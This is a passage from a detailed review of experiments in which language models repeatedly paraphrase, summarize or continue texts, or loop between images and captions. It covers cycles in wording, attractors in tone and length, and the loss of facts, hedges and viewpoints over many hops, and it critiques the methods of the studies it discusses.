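A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83, so its texts differed on average by 0.17 from those two rounds earlier. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, the lowest of the eight. Texts that differed from those two rounds earlier by 0.68, the distance the researchers give for a direct paraphrase, would score 0.32. The score alone cannot identify a cycle, because a text that never changed would also score 1. The evidence for alternation is a comparison of every round with every other, in which odd rounds resemble one another and so do even rounds.

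The likely reason is that a paraphrase has to differ from its source. If the model's most likely rewording of sentence A is B, and its most likely rewording of B is A, it will alternate between them. Wang and colleagues tested this by also showing the model the version before the source and requiring a text that differed from both, and the chains then settled into a cycle of three.

The models' wording also became more predictable. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each point, so a perplexity of 1 means certainty. It fell over the rounds, reaching 1.19 in one experiment with GPT-4o-mini. The reverse perplexity, which measures how hard it is for the model to predict the source from its paraphrase, started high and fell to about the same level, so by then the model could predict either version from the other.

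Other tasks that a model can reverse gave similar scores on longer texts: 0.80 for paraphrasing, 0.86 for polishing, 0.83 for simplifying, 0.65 for switching between informal and formal style, and 0.87 for translating between English and Chinese. The last two scores are weaker evidence of a spontaneous cycle because the instructions themselves alternated. A text translated into Chinese and back is in English again after two steps regardless of the model's tendencies. The scores do show that the round trip changed the text little.

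Wang and colleagues tried several ways to break the cycle:

- Picking one of four differently worded instructions at random each round did not stop it, and neither did alternating among four models. Texts written by other models even became more predictable to Llama 3 8B as the rounds went on.
- Raising the temperature from 0.6 to as much as 1.5 made successive texts differ more, but they still alternated. Higher temperatures produced nonsense.
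- Changing 5% of the text after each round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 with synonyms and to 0.62 with swapped words.
- A long instruction that asked for varied vocabulary and sentence structure lowered it from 0.80 to 0.67.

To weaken the cycle, they recommend generating several paraphrases each round and passing on a random one, whereas their main experiments passed on the most probable. Picking the least probable weakened the cycle further but lost more of the meaning. In ordinary use, a model writes one version and passes it on, which is closer to choosing at random than to choosing the most probable, so real relays may alternate less than these scores suggest.

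### When the wording settles but the meaning does not

A cycle in wording could limit the loss of meaning, since a chain that keeps returning to the same two sentences has stopped losing information. Wang and colleagues found some support for this when they compared each paraphrase with the original using embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Similarity dropped at the first paraphrase and then changed little for most models. The models with the strongest cycles also produced the paraphrases most similar to the original.

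But the cycle preserves only what is left when it begins. One of their texts praises Australia, and these phrases come from its first seven paraphrases:

| Hop | Where people shop | Verdict on Australia |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "diverse shopping areas" | "the best country in the world" |
| 2 | "vibrant shopping districts" | "truly the best place in the world" |
| 3 | "lively shopping areas" | "undoubtedly one of the finest places in the world" |
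| 4 | "vibrant shopping districts" | "truly one of the most exceptional places in the world" |
| 5 | "lively shopping areas" | "truly one of the most remarkable places in the world" |
| 6 | "vibrant shopping districts" | "indeed one of the most extraordinary places in the world" |
| 7 | "lively shopping areas" | "truly one of the most remarkable places on Earth" |

The description of the shops alternates from hop 2 on. Australia changes from the best country to one of the best places, and the original claim never returns. In the original, goods from all over the world "are made right here on our shores". In the first paraphrase they are only available there, and no later hop could correct this because the original was not part of its input. One text is not enough to establish how often such changes occur, but they can occur even when the periodicity score is high.

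A measure of meaning can also miss a cycle in wording. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) gave a small DeepSeek model the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In one chain, the model had to make the sentence slightly more natural while preserving its meaning exactly. In the other, it had to summarize the sentence and then negate its main idea. Each chain ran for 50 hops, and Tacheny tracked the similarity between embeddings on a scale adjusted to human judgments.

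The rewriting chain settled. Neighbouring sentences had similarities between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. In the negating chain, similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2 and the sentences formed no lasting cluster. Tacheny concludes that the instruction, rather than the model, determines whether a chain settles. The instruction clearly mattered, but he tested only one model, so he could not compare the instruction's effect with the model's. He also used only one starting sentence and could not check whether others would end up in the same place.

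Tacheny reports no oscillation in either chain, but the wording of the rewriting chain, which he prints almost in full, does alternate. From hop 3 to hop 13, music bridges "cultural divides" in every odd-numbered sentence and transcends "cultural boundaries" in every even-numbered one. From hop 35 to hop 42, the wording alternates in the same way between an emotional or universal "language" and an emotional "vocabulary". Both versions mean nearly the same, so embeddings that track meaning would put them close together and show a single stable cluster. Tacheny's result therefore agrees with that of Wang and colleagues more closely than it first appears, although his alternations eventually broke down. They may have done so because he passed on a single sample each time instead of the most probable of ten.

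The meaning of the text changed even within the stable cluster. The original says that music can connect people. By hop 16, the text says that music has done so "for centuries", and later versions say that it does so through shared emotions, which the original does not mention. The original's "generations" became eras, then time periods, and at hop 50 music connects people across "time zones". Each rewrite is close to the one before, much as in Bartlett's chain from owl to cat. Tacheny describes the core message as fixed, and the similarity score also suggests this. Measuring periodicity or similarity cannot replace checking whether a text's particular claims are still there.

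### Loops between pictures and captions

Much less of the original content survives in chains that alternate between a model that draws a picture from a text and one that describes the picture. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes images. They started from 100 deliberately varied scene descriptions and ran each for 100 rounds at seven temperatures.

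One chain began with a prime minister studying strategy documents before a military action, moved to people reading in an increasingly grand library, and ended with a luxurious room decorated in red. The researchers sorted the final descriptions from the 700 chains into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial interiors. They call the result "visual elevator music". Step-to-step changes levelled off after about 20 rounds.

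The number 12 is tentative because it comes from a clustering method that divides any collection into groups, and some of the groups are broad, such as landscapes and animals in dramatic light. When the researchers analysed each temperature separately, the same method produced between 14 and 20 groups. The chains ended in several regions rather than at a single attractor, so the starting text may still have influenced where each chain ended, but the study does not measure how much. In some longer runs, chains occasionally moved from one motif to another.

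The loss of the original story is easier to explain. A picture cannot show that a peace deal is fragile, so some of the text is lost in the first image. LLaVA then describes that image in at most 50 words, and the image generator invents whatever the description leaves out. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) describes a similar loop that started from "a happy day". The pictures drifted from a wedding photo shoot to a walk in a garden, and all of them fitted the original words. Loops that started from a picture stayed much closer to it, which the paper attributes to a picture being more specific than a short text.

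Similarity between consecutive outputs is not enough to show that such a loop has converged, because a loop that moved slowly and steadily away from its start would also show it. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that consecutive descriptions and images in its loops were very similar, took this as a sign of rapid convergence, and ran only one round in its main experiments.

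The choice of describing model seems to matter more than the choice of image generator. Hintze and colleagues tested four of each in every combination. The describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed per step, and the image generator for only 0.2%. They told the describing models to use "vivid, artistic terms" and did not test a plainer instruction. Repeating that request a hundred times may have produced some of the drama in those lighthouse scenes.

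## Telephone-game experiments on tone, difficulty and length

Telephone-game experiments use longer and more ordinary texts, such as stories, news articles and angry comments. Researchers score each version on some property, such as how positive it is, and track the score along the chain. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) ran the first such study with a language model. They took material from five earlier experiments with human chains and, in most cases, asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT to shorten a story, then to shorten its own summary, and then to shorten the result. They had registered in advance their prediction that ChatGPT would keep the same kinds of content as people had.

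### What ChatGPT kept when it shortened stories

In one story, Sarah and James are getting ready for a dinner party that could win James a promotion. Some details fit gender stereotypes (Sarah gets her hair done) and others contradict them (James vacuums the house). The researchers counted how many details of each kind survived, and did the same for other kinds of content in the other experiments. The last column of the table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of each kind that survived.

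| Material | What ChatGPT kept more of | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| A dinner party | Details that fit gender stereotypes, over details that contradict them | 6 |
| A young woman's flight | Negative events, over positive ones | 12 |
| A student's life | Social information, over nonsocial information | 32 |
| Reports on consumer products | Threats, over other statements | 52 |
| Two creation myths | Negative, social and biologically strange content, over the rest | 8 |

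All five differences go in the same direction as in the human experiments. ChatGPT also tended to interpret ambiguous details negatively. In the story about the flight, a young man takes an old woman's bag, and he could be helping or robbing her.

ChatGPT's results did not fully match those from human chains. People had passed on gossip about as well as other social information, but ChatGPT strongly preferred gossip. ChatGPT also favoured the gender stereotype from the first summary on, unlike early participants in the human chains. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that human biases can differ between attention, memory and communication, while a language model's biases can only come from its training text.

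The two largest differences have other possible explanations. The story about the student combines four passages, about forest fires in Colorado, a walk to the swimming pool, a missed lecture, and an affair with a married professor that leaves her pregnant. In the human experiment, each passage went down its own chain, so participants didn't have to choose between them. Acerbi and Stubbersfield joined them into one story with the affair at the end, and almost anyone who had to shorten it would keep the affair and drop the weather. For the product reports, ChatGPT had to choose which statements a friend most needs to hear before buying, for instance, a pair of running shoes, rather than write a summary. It dropped one statement at a time until three of eight were left. A warning that the shoes can cause sprained ankles fits that request better than a statement that they only come in white.

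Each experiment used one to three texts, with five chains per text, and the chains varied little. The results are therefore good evidence of how ChatGPT shortens these particular texts, but much weaker evidence that it has general preferences, such as one for social information. Acerbi and Stubbersfield call for tests with more stories.

Most of the change happened in the first summary, and the next two summaries largely repeated the first. The corresponding human experiments had shown the same pattern. Acerbi and Stubbersfield conclude that a single summary is enough to produce the biases, so their chains provide little evidence about whether a weak bias accumulates. The chains also cannot show an attractor, because all the chains for a story began with the same text.

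### Fifty hops from twenty starting texts

Perez and colleagues ran much longer chains, starting from 20 texts: five scientific abstracts that ranged from easy to difficult, five social media comments that ranged from harmless to toxic, five news articles chosen to vary in positivity, and five news articles chosen to vary in length. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, and two sizes of Llama 3 (8B and 70B). They ran five chains of 50 hops for each combination of text, model and instruction. With three instructions, this made 1,800 chains.

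The tightest instruction was to rephrase the text without modifying its meaning. The second was to create a new, original text inspired by the one received. The third was to continue the text and output only the new part, so after one step the original was lost except for what the continuation revealed about it.

One starting text is a furious message to someone who had accused the writer of lying and sneered at the writer's service in Vietnam. The writer calls the recipient an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After GPT-3.5 rephrased the message 50 times, it was a calm note objecting to the recipient's "lack of empathy, arrogance, and insincerity". It also said "I need to end our friendship", although the writer of the original insists that the two are not friends. The chain with the second instruction ended in a reflection on authentic relationships, and the continuing chain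 ended in a eulogy for a dear friend.

Perez and colleagues scored every text automatically on four properties:

- Toxicity is the probability, according to a trained classifier, that the text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. It runs from 0 to 1.
- Positivity runs from −1 to 1. A program called VADER computes it from ratings of individual words.
- Difficulty is the Gunning-Fog index, which combines sentence length with the share of long words and roughly gives the years of schooling a reader needs.
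- Length is the number of characters.

The researchers first checked whether the scores kept changing after the first hop. For each model, instruction and property, they compared the 100 scores after hop 1 with those after each later hop. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and computes how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. In most cases this probability fell steadily along the chain, often to nearly zero. It did so less often when the instruction was to rephrase.

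The first output is often a poor guide to later ones. Difficulty, for example, stayed about the same after one hop but changed greatly over the whole chain. The exact probabilities are less reliable because the 100 scores come from only 20 starting texts and are not independent. The test also cannot distinguish an attractor from other kinds of drift.

### Fitting a line to the chains

To look for attractors, Perez and colleagues plotted each chain's final score against its initial score and fitted a straight line:

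final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

Suppose *I* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.2. A text that starts at 0 then ends the chain at 0.4, and a text that starts at 1 ends at 0.6. The difference between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.2, so the attractor's strength, 1 − *s*, is the 0.8 of the difference that the chain removed.

If the two final texts go through a second chain of 50 hops, the formula gives 0.48 and 0.52, and a third chain would give 0.496 and 0.504. These values approach 0.5, the only value that the formula leaves unchanged, which is the attractor's position. For any line, setting the final value equal to the initial value and solving gives this position as *I*/(1 − *s*). In the example it is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

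A chain approaches such a point whenever *s* is between −1 and 1. This was true of all 72 combinations of model, instruction and property, so every combination had an attractor by this definition. The strength applies to a full chain of 50 hops, and a shorter chain would normally remove less of the difference.

### Looser instructions, stronger attractors

Attractors were strongest when the model had to continue the text and weakest when it had to rephrase it. The researchers estimated that continuing increased the strength by between 0.22 and 0.42 compared with rephrasing, and taking inspiration fell in between. (All the ranges here are 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with a probability of 95% if the statistical model is right.)

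The three instructions differ in more than looseness, since a continuing chain discards the original text and a rephrasing chain does not. Perez and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with Llama 3 8B that varied only one phrase. The model had to write a new text inspired by the old one while making "very minor", "a few small", "moderate", "notable" or "radical" changes. Looser instructions again produced stronger attractors, except for length. The researchers point out that an instruction to make minor changes mostly restricts content and hardly restricts length.

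Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties, by at least 0.13. The results were similar with five other phrasings of each instruction and with 100 starting texts instead of 20, but the researchers ran both checks only with Llama 3 8B.

Perez and colleagues found that raising the temperature made attractors stronger when Llama 3 8B rephrased or took inspiration from a text, but not when it continued one. They measured how little the end of a chain depends on its beginning. A more random rewrite erases more of the beginning, while in continuation chains the original is gone at any temperature. Ren and colleagues found that chains converged faster at lower temperatures, but they measured how sure the model became of a single rule, which randomness reduces.

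Perez and colleagues also compared Mixtral and Llama 3 70B with their base versions, which had not yet undergone the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The fine-tuned versions had a stronger attractor for toxicity and a weaker one for difficulty. Their texts drifted toward shorter lengths and greater difficulty than those of the base models, while the positions of the toxicity and positivity attractors hardly differed. They suggest that developers may already have filtered the training data for tone. Base models also do not reliably follow instructions. If a base model continues a text instead of rephrasing it, the comparison is partly between two different tasks.

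### Differences between models

GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, probably the two most capable models in the study, had weaker attractors than GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral. Newer models might therefore have even weaker attractors, but six models are too few to establish a trend.

The models also differed in where their texts ended up. On average, texts became shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and longer with Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini. Llama 3 8B's texts ended up less positive than those of four of the other five models. All the models' texts ended up with nearly the same toxicity, within about 0.01 of one another.

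The statistical comparison found no significant differences in position for difficulty or length, but it was very unlikely to find any. Nearly all of its intervals are about 5.5 units wide, which is the width they would have without any data if the analysis assumed in advance that each effect was around one unit or less, as the analysis of strength did. That assumption is reasonable on a scale from −1 to 1, but length is measured in characters, so it would limit the expected effects on length to around one character or less.

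In an example from Perez and colleagues, when the instruction was to take inspiration from the text, Mistral-7B's first output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine hops Llama 3 8B's output was much less toxic. A developer who compared only first outputs would therefore choose the wrong model for a long chain. However, the example comes from one of the 20 starting texts, with five chains per model, and a few such reversals would probably occur by chance across so many texts, properties and pairs of models. Both models' toxicity attractors are also near zero, so the reversal probably reflects how fast each model removed toxicity from this particular text rather than a lasting difference between them.

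In an appendix, Perez and colleagues mixed Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B in the same chain. The mixed chains often settled between the two models' positions, but not always. If each model moved every text a fixed share of the way toward its own position, a chain that alternated between them would always end up in between. The exceptions might be noise, or they might occur because a model treats another model's text differently from its own, even when both texts have the same score.

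### Whether texts become more positive

ChatGPT's summaries kept negative events better than positive ones, but in Perez and colleagues' chains, looser instructions led to more positive texts. The attractor for positivity was 0.09 to 0.45 higher when models continued a text than when they rephrased it, and the figures for taking inspiration from a text were similar. Rephrasing changed the overall distribution of positivity much less.

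These results can both be right. A summarizer has to leave out some events, and a broken seatbelt matters more to the story of a flight than a comfortable seat. A model that writes a new text can switch to a more cheerful subject, as GPT-3.5 did when it turned the message about Vietnam into an essay on relationships. Whether tone becomes more positive or more negative therefore depends on the task, and a test of summaries would not predict the direction for the other two instructions.

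Single rewrites by other models show no common direction in sentiment either. *CLEAR* (2025) had Llama 3.1 improve argumentative texts. The sentiment score fell in nearly half the texts and rose in more than a quarter, while the average barely changed, and the paper concludes that the model tends toward a neutral tone. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that revised essays increased positive sentiment by 37–54% and negative sentiment by 24–38%. A net score like VADER's could stay the same despite such a change, because positive and negative words cancel out.

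### What a straight line can hide

The presence of an attractor in all 72 combinations proves little by itself. Perez and colleagues chose starting texts that covered a wide range of scores. For *s* to reach 1, the final scores would have to be spread at least as widely, and texts that started higher would still have to tend to score higher. If a process's output doesn't depend on its input, *s* is near 0. For example, a program that returned a random newspaper article for every input would have a flat line, and therefore an attractor of strength 1 at the average positivity of newspaper articles, even though its outputs would be as varied as the articles themselves. A useful attractor therefore also requires the final texts to be close together.

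Toxicity passes this test, since the scores quickly gathered in a narrow peak near 0. But 0 is the bottom of the scale, so a steady loss of toxicity would produce the same peak. The line for toxicity also depends mostly on the five comments chosen for it, because abstracts and news articles are rarely toxic. The toxic comments still did not stay toxic, but these limitations make it hard to compare the strength of this attractor with that of length, which has no such endpoint nearby.

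Positivity in the two Llama models fails the test because the final scores had two peaks, which a straight line cannot represent. For example, suppose starting texts were spread evenly from −1 to 1, every chain that started below 0 ended at −0.6, and every other chain ended at 0.6. The best-fitting line would have a slope of 0.9, which implies a weak attractor of strength 0.1 at position 0, but there would actually be two strong attractors and no chain would end near 0. If each chain instead ended at −0.6 or 0.6 by the toss of a coin, the estimated position would still be 0 but the estimated strength would be 1.

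Llama 3 8B's lower position may only mean that more of its chains ended in the negative peak. Some of the gap between the peaks may come from VADER, which adds up the word ratings and compresses the total to between −1 and 1. A long text that is only mildly positive or negative can therefore score close to 1 or −1.

Sudden changes are another problem. When Mistral-7B continued a text about making Chinese chess accessible to disabled players, it produced 12 hashtags at one hop and 283 at the next. By hop 45 it was writing only hashtags with short descriptions. Perez and colleagues removed the hashtags before their main analysis and discussed them separately. That was reasonable for measuring ordinary text, but it means the length estimates exclude this breakdown. They also fitted their lines to hop 50 alone, so they would have missed half of any alternation between odd-numbered and even-numbered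 hops like the one Wang and colleagues found.

Perez and colleagues checked their method by fitting new lines to only the first ten hops and comparing the predicted attractors with the scores at hop 50. The distributions had moved toward the predicted positions and were narrower where the predicted attractor was stronger. This is evidence that the lines predict where chains are heading, since the predictions could easily have been wrong. But the researchers judged the match by eye, and the texts at hop 50 came from the same chains as those at hop 10.

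A process with no lasting attraction could also pass this check. Suppose a model moves each text four-fifths of the way to 0.5 at the first hop and returns it unchanged at every later hop. A text that starts at 0 then stays at 0.4, and one that starts at 1 stays at 0.6. Fitting at hop 10 or hop 50 gives the same line as the earlier example, with *I* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.2. The check succeeds because the predicted position, 0.5, is in the middle of the final scores. But a second chain would leave the first text at 0.4, not move it to 0.48 as the line predicts.

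The example is plausible because the first summary produced most of the change in Acerbi and Stubbersfield's chains. Perez and colleagues' comparison with hop 1 rules out this pattern for many of their combinations, but less clearly for rephrasing. Each line runs from a human text to a model's text, whereas a second chain would start from a model's text. A line from hop 10 to hop 50 would avoid this problem. Another test would be to run some final texts from above and below the estimated position through another 50 hops.

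### Newer models and a missing control

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a direct rerun with models from 2025 or 2026. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) uses chains twice as long and has people read the results, but it is a different experiment.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had four models rephrase 450 sentences 50 times. When the models always chose the most probable next word, most chains soon repeated a sentence exactly or cycled through a few. Given "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5 alternated between "begin" and "start", while Llama 3.1 alternated between a story that "commences" and a narrative that "begins". With random sampling, chains took longer to repeat, and some kept producing new sentences. The main models are again from 2024 or earlier, but in one test GPT-4o-mini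 took turns with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 2026 model, and some sentences still recurred.

Geng and colleagues counted sentences and did not score their tone, but they note that a language model's chains are not guaranteed to approach the same long-run distribution from every start. Using a single line for all 20 starting texts assumes this convergence, and the two peaks in the Llama models may be a sign that it does not occur.

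Perez and colleagues also had no control that rewrote texts repeatedly without a language model. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) included a control without a language model in a study of computer programs. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite altered small programs that steer an agent around a grid. It made 300 changes in each chain, and the researchers kept every valid change, so nothing favoured better programs. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led to a program structure that had already occurred in that chain. The control, a conventional method that replaces a randomly chosen part of the program with random code, did not converge in a comparable way from the same starting programs. So the repetition came from using the language model, not from repeated rewriting itself.

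The random method would probably have looked like an attractor in Perez and colleagues' analysis. It eventually replaces every part of the starting program, so a line relating final length to initial length, for example, would be nearly flat, which by their formula means an attractor strength close to 1.

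## Telephone-game experiments on facts, certainty and arguments

A news story can keep its length and tone while its events change, so the scores used by Perez and colleagues don't show whether a chain still gets the facts right. Ghafouri and Ferrara examined the content itself in *Lost Before Translation*. They passed texts through chains of 100 copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash, at a temperature of 1, and ran every chain 100 times. Each copy was told that its text came from an AI agent and that it had to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". After hop 100, one more copy rewrote the message for a human reader.

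### Details about a library

The first text was an invented 195-word news article about the city of Riverside's plan to renovate three libraries. The researchers listed 26 details and tracked which were still present at each hop. About 9 were left at the end. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 hops, and the messages shrank to about 50 words. In the table, a half-life is the number of hops after which half the details of that kind are gone.

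| Kind of detail | Example | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Riverside | 100% after 100 hops |
| Organization | City Council | 50% after 100 hops |
| Money and quantities | $4.7 million | Half-life of more than 100 hops |
| Dates | September 2026 | 35% after 100 hops |
| Votes | 6–3 | 30% after 100 hops |
| Percentages, quotations and durations | 27% oppose the plan | Half-life of 1 to 3 hops |
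| Hedges and claims | The budget is "likely to increase" | Half-life of 1 hop |

This ranking is weak evidence about kinds of detail in general, because the article contains only one place, one organization and one sum of money. The perfect score for places reflects only the word "Riverside", which almost any summary of the article would mention. The final message printed in the paper still names the mayor, but not the library director or the councilman who voted against the plan. Whether a detail survives may depend more on its importance to the story than on its kind. The study shows a loss that levels off, but this doesn't establish an attractor, because every chain began with the same article.

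Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the process as compression without substitution, meaning that the model deletes details without replacing them, but their own examples contradict this. The article mentions a parks project that went 40% over budget in 2019. In the final message, the library project may go up to 40% over budget, and construction starts in January 2024, a year that appears nowhere in the article. In a later study, a short post about a new job in Seattle ended as a message about someone who needs housing near a light rail line, which the post never mentioned. Counting surviving details would miss such errors and might count the 40% as preserved.

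### An attractor for certainty

The second study used ten texts about artificial sweeteners and body weight. The most hedged one calls the connection "speculative", while the most assertive one calls weight loss a "biological certainty". The originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10. After 100 hops, the hedged texts had become more assertive and the assertive ones less so, and the ten average scores lay within 0.60 points of one another, around 4.4.

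This is the clearest attractor in any of the telephone games, because the chains started on both sides of it and it lies well away from both ends of the scale. Its strength is about 0.88, since the range shrank from 4.81 to 0.60. The researchers also report that the variance between the texts fell by 98.5%. This figure is larger because variance is a squared distance, but it describes the same shrinkage. Chains from the five more assertive texts still finished 0.25 points above the others. The researchers report this gap as 0.45 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was only about 0.56 points, which means that the individual messages ended close together, as their averages did.

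The most assertive texts lost more than the most hedged ones gained because the researchers chose assertive texts that started farther from the score of about 4.4 where both ended. The assertive texts fell 2.8 points from 7.2, and the hedged ones rose 2 points from 2.4. Ghafouri and Ferrara instead take the difference as a sign that the model penalizes overclaiming more than hedging.

The results of the first two studies seem to conflict. The library article lost its hedges almost at once, which should make a text more certain, yet the overconfident texts about sweeteners became less certain. Shortening could explain both results, because a short message can leave out words like "perhaps", which make a claim less certain, as well as words like "undeniably", which make it more certain.

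One of the printed examples fits this explanation well. It began by calling sweeteners "undeniably the superior substitutes for sugar" and ended as a single sentence about people using them to cut calories and manage their weight. Ghafouri and Ferrara write that the chains added markers of uncertainty to overconfident texts, but this text only lost its emphasis. A plain statement may simply score 4.4.

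Losing a hedge makes a claim more certain only if the claim survives. In the library article, claims disappeared as quickly as hedges, and the researchers did not score those messages for certainty. A hedged text about sweeteners gives better evidence that claims can become more certain as they are retold. In the original, people's preferences "might simply shift elsewhere", while in the final message, later eating "typically" cancels out the saved calories. The final message still describes the overall impact on weight as inconclusive, and a single score for the whole text cannot show that one claim became more certain while another did not.

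### Certainty in ordinary paraphrases

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase or rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, without asking them to select or shorten anything. Another model then judged whether the source or the new version sounded more certain. In one example, a report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for an unusually large space behind the breastbone, and the paraphrase stated it as the cause.

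Between 30% and 49% of the outputs changed the level of certainty, depending on the model. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, although Llama 3.3 70B lowered it more often in radiology sentences. The judging model agreed with the consensus of human raters more closely than the average rater did, but the raters agreed only weakly with one another.

Belem and colleagues also ran chains of five paraphrases. For scientific findings, nearly all the change came at the first hop. For radiology, the share of sentences more certain than the original kept growing. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20% after one hop to 40% after five. The share that were less certain hardly changed. Five hops are too few to tell where the increase would stop.

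Real sentences from science and medicine are often hedged and rarely claim the certainty of mathematical fact. A model that moves every text toward a moderate level of certainty will therefore mostly make such sentences more certain. The results partly fit this pattern, because models were more likely to raise the certainty of sentences that started out uncertain.

But a single attractor at a moderate level of certainty would not explain all the results. Four of the five models raised the certainty of 50–75% of the least certain scientific sentences but lowered the certainty of only 20–50% of the most certain ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made about a fifth of the most certain sentences even more certain. The position of the attractor probably depends on the model, the subject and the instruction, so Section 4.4 describes one model's summaries of texts about sweeteners.

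Summaries can remove doubt in a single step. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), 62.5% of summaries of ambiguous dialogues presented an open question as settled. Hedges also disappear in the simulated company workflows covered in a later section.

### From people who disagree to a list of trade-offs

The third text in *Lost Before Translation* presents three views on how organizations should handle personal data. One stresses the benefits of wide access, one the risks, and one the effect on public trust. The text attributes each view to its supporters and adds that every approach has drawbacks.

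After 100 hops, the messages retained an average of 0.91 of the three views, and only 59% still acknowledged the trade-offs. Words such as "framework" and "pillars" became 74% more common. One final message is a numbered list with headings such as "Trust vs. Effectiveness". It no longer attributes opinions to anyone, and it presents the disagreement between people as competing goals for a manager to balance.

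The figure of 0.91 probably exaggerates the loss. The researchers counted a view as present only if a message contained at least two words from a list for that view, so they could miss views expressed in other words. The numbered list still covers the benefits of data, the risks and trust, but it no longer includes the people who held the views or most of their reasons.

The average also doesn't show how differently the chains ended. A language model rated how far each text presented an analytical framework, from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 1.33 to 3.29. The standard deviation at the end was 1.88, close to the maximum of about 1.98 for that average, which would require every text to score either 1 or 5. So the chains must have split into two groups, with somewhat more than half near the top of the scale and most of the rest near the bottom, rather than typically ending in a mild mixture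 of viewpoints and framework.

The same calculation weakens the claim that the messages stayed neutral. The average rating for prescriptive language rose only from 1.04 to 1.88, but the standard deviation of 1.46 means that some messages must have scored 5, the most prescriptive rating. The researchers did not measure which side those messages took, if any.

### Strong arguments and weak ones

For the fourth study, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote two debates, one about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes and one about a controversial speaker at a university. Each debate has one strong and one weak argument on each side. When one message contained all four arguments, the strong ones scored 0.25 at the end of the chain and the weak ones 0.14. When each argument had its own message, the gap mostly disappeared. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that competition within a message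 favours persuasive arguments.

However, an argument's score is the share of eight listed words or phrases that still occur, and the lists are uneven. The final message about the speaker names the four considerations once each, as "pillars", and gives no reasons for any of them. This is how it scores:

| Consideration | Listed words it contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Free expression (strong) | "free expression", "expression" | 0.25 |
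| Educational value (weak) | "educational" | 0.125 |
| Physical safety (strong) | "physical safety", "safety" | 0.25 |
| Institutional reputation (weak) | "reputation" | 0.125 |

The strong arguments score twice as high as the weak ones because their names contain two listed items instead of one. The averages, 0.25 and 0.125, almost exactly match the study's. If most of the messages looked like this one, the main result comes from the word lists.

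The comparison with arguments that travelled alone has the same weakness, because an argument alone in a message keeps more of its vocabulary. The reputation argument scored 0.38 alone and 0.15 alongside others, while the safety argument scored about the same in both conditions, as one would expect if sharing a message reduces every argument to its name. The order of the arguments is another possible cause, since the strong ones always came first and third. The strength ratings are also less reliable than they appear. The researchers adapted the distinction between strong and weak arguments from earlier research with people, but only a language model rated these particular arguments.

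Arguments on the two sides survived about equally well, with scores of 0.19 for those in favour and 0.20 for those against. But both sides would also score the same in the message in the table, so this result is weak evidence about political slant.

### Reporting an emotion instead of expressing it

The last studies used five versions of a post by someone leaving a job after five years and moving to Seattle. The versions ranged from a flat announcement to one with capital letters and happy tears. All five became less intense along the chain. On a scale from 1 to 7, the two most intense posts each lost more than three points, and the middle one lost less than one. By contrast, Breithaupt and colleagues had found that people's retellings kept a story's emotional tone.

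Ghafouri and Ferrara compare the result to a thermostat set at about 2, but their averages do not fit a single setting very well. The second most intense post ended at 1.50, below the mild one, while the most intense ended at 3.65. Fitting a line to the five starting and final averages, as Perez and colleagues did for their chains, gives an attractor with a strength of only 0.54 and a position of about 0.5. That position is below the lowest possible score, so the posts mostly lost intensity without approaching a common level.

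The most intense post ended as a message in which "the user" feels a mix of high excitement and significant anxiety. The message names these emotions but no longer expresses them, perhaps because the instruction put the model in the position of one agent briefing another. This may also be why emotions often stayed recognizable in another experiment with five posts, each expressing a different emotion. After 100 hops, a language model still recognized anxiety in 96% of the anxious chains, anger in 94% of the angry ones and joy in 89% of the joyful ones.

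Hope survived in only 32% of its chains and mostly turned into joy in the rest. Disgust survived in 4%, and 61% of the chains that began with disgust ended as hope. The judging model had to choose one of the five emotions, with no option to answer "none". The messages from the disgusted post ended up almost exactly neutral on average, so "hope" may have been the nearest available label for a neutral message about a new job.

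At the extra hop, the model got a new instruction, to rewrite the message for a human reader, and this changed anxiety and anger more than the previous hundred hops had. Recognizable anxiety fell from 96% to 27% and anger from 94% to 59%, with hope replacing most of what was lost. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that training a model to be helpful also teaches it to encourage people.

### How people read the results

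In each of five surveys, about 200 people read either the originals or the final messages. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of questions about its facts correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the final message. The final message no longer contained two of the four answers, the number of new jobs and the councilman's name, so the lower score does not mean that it was harder to remember.

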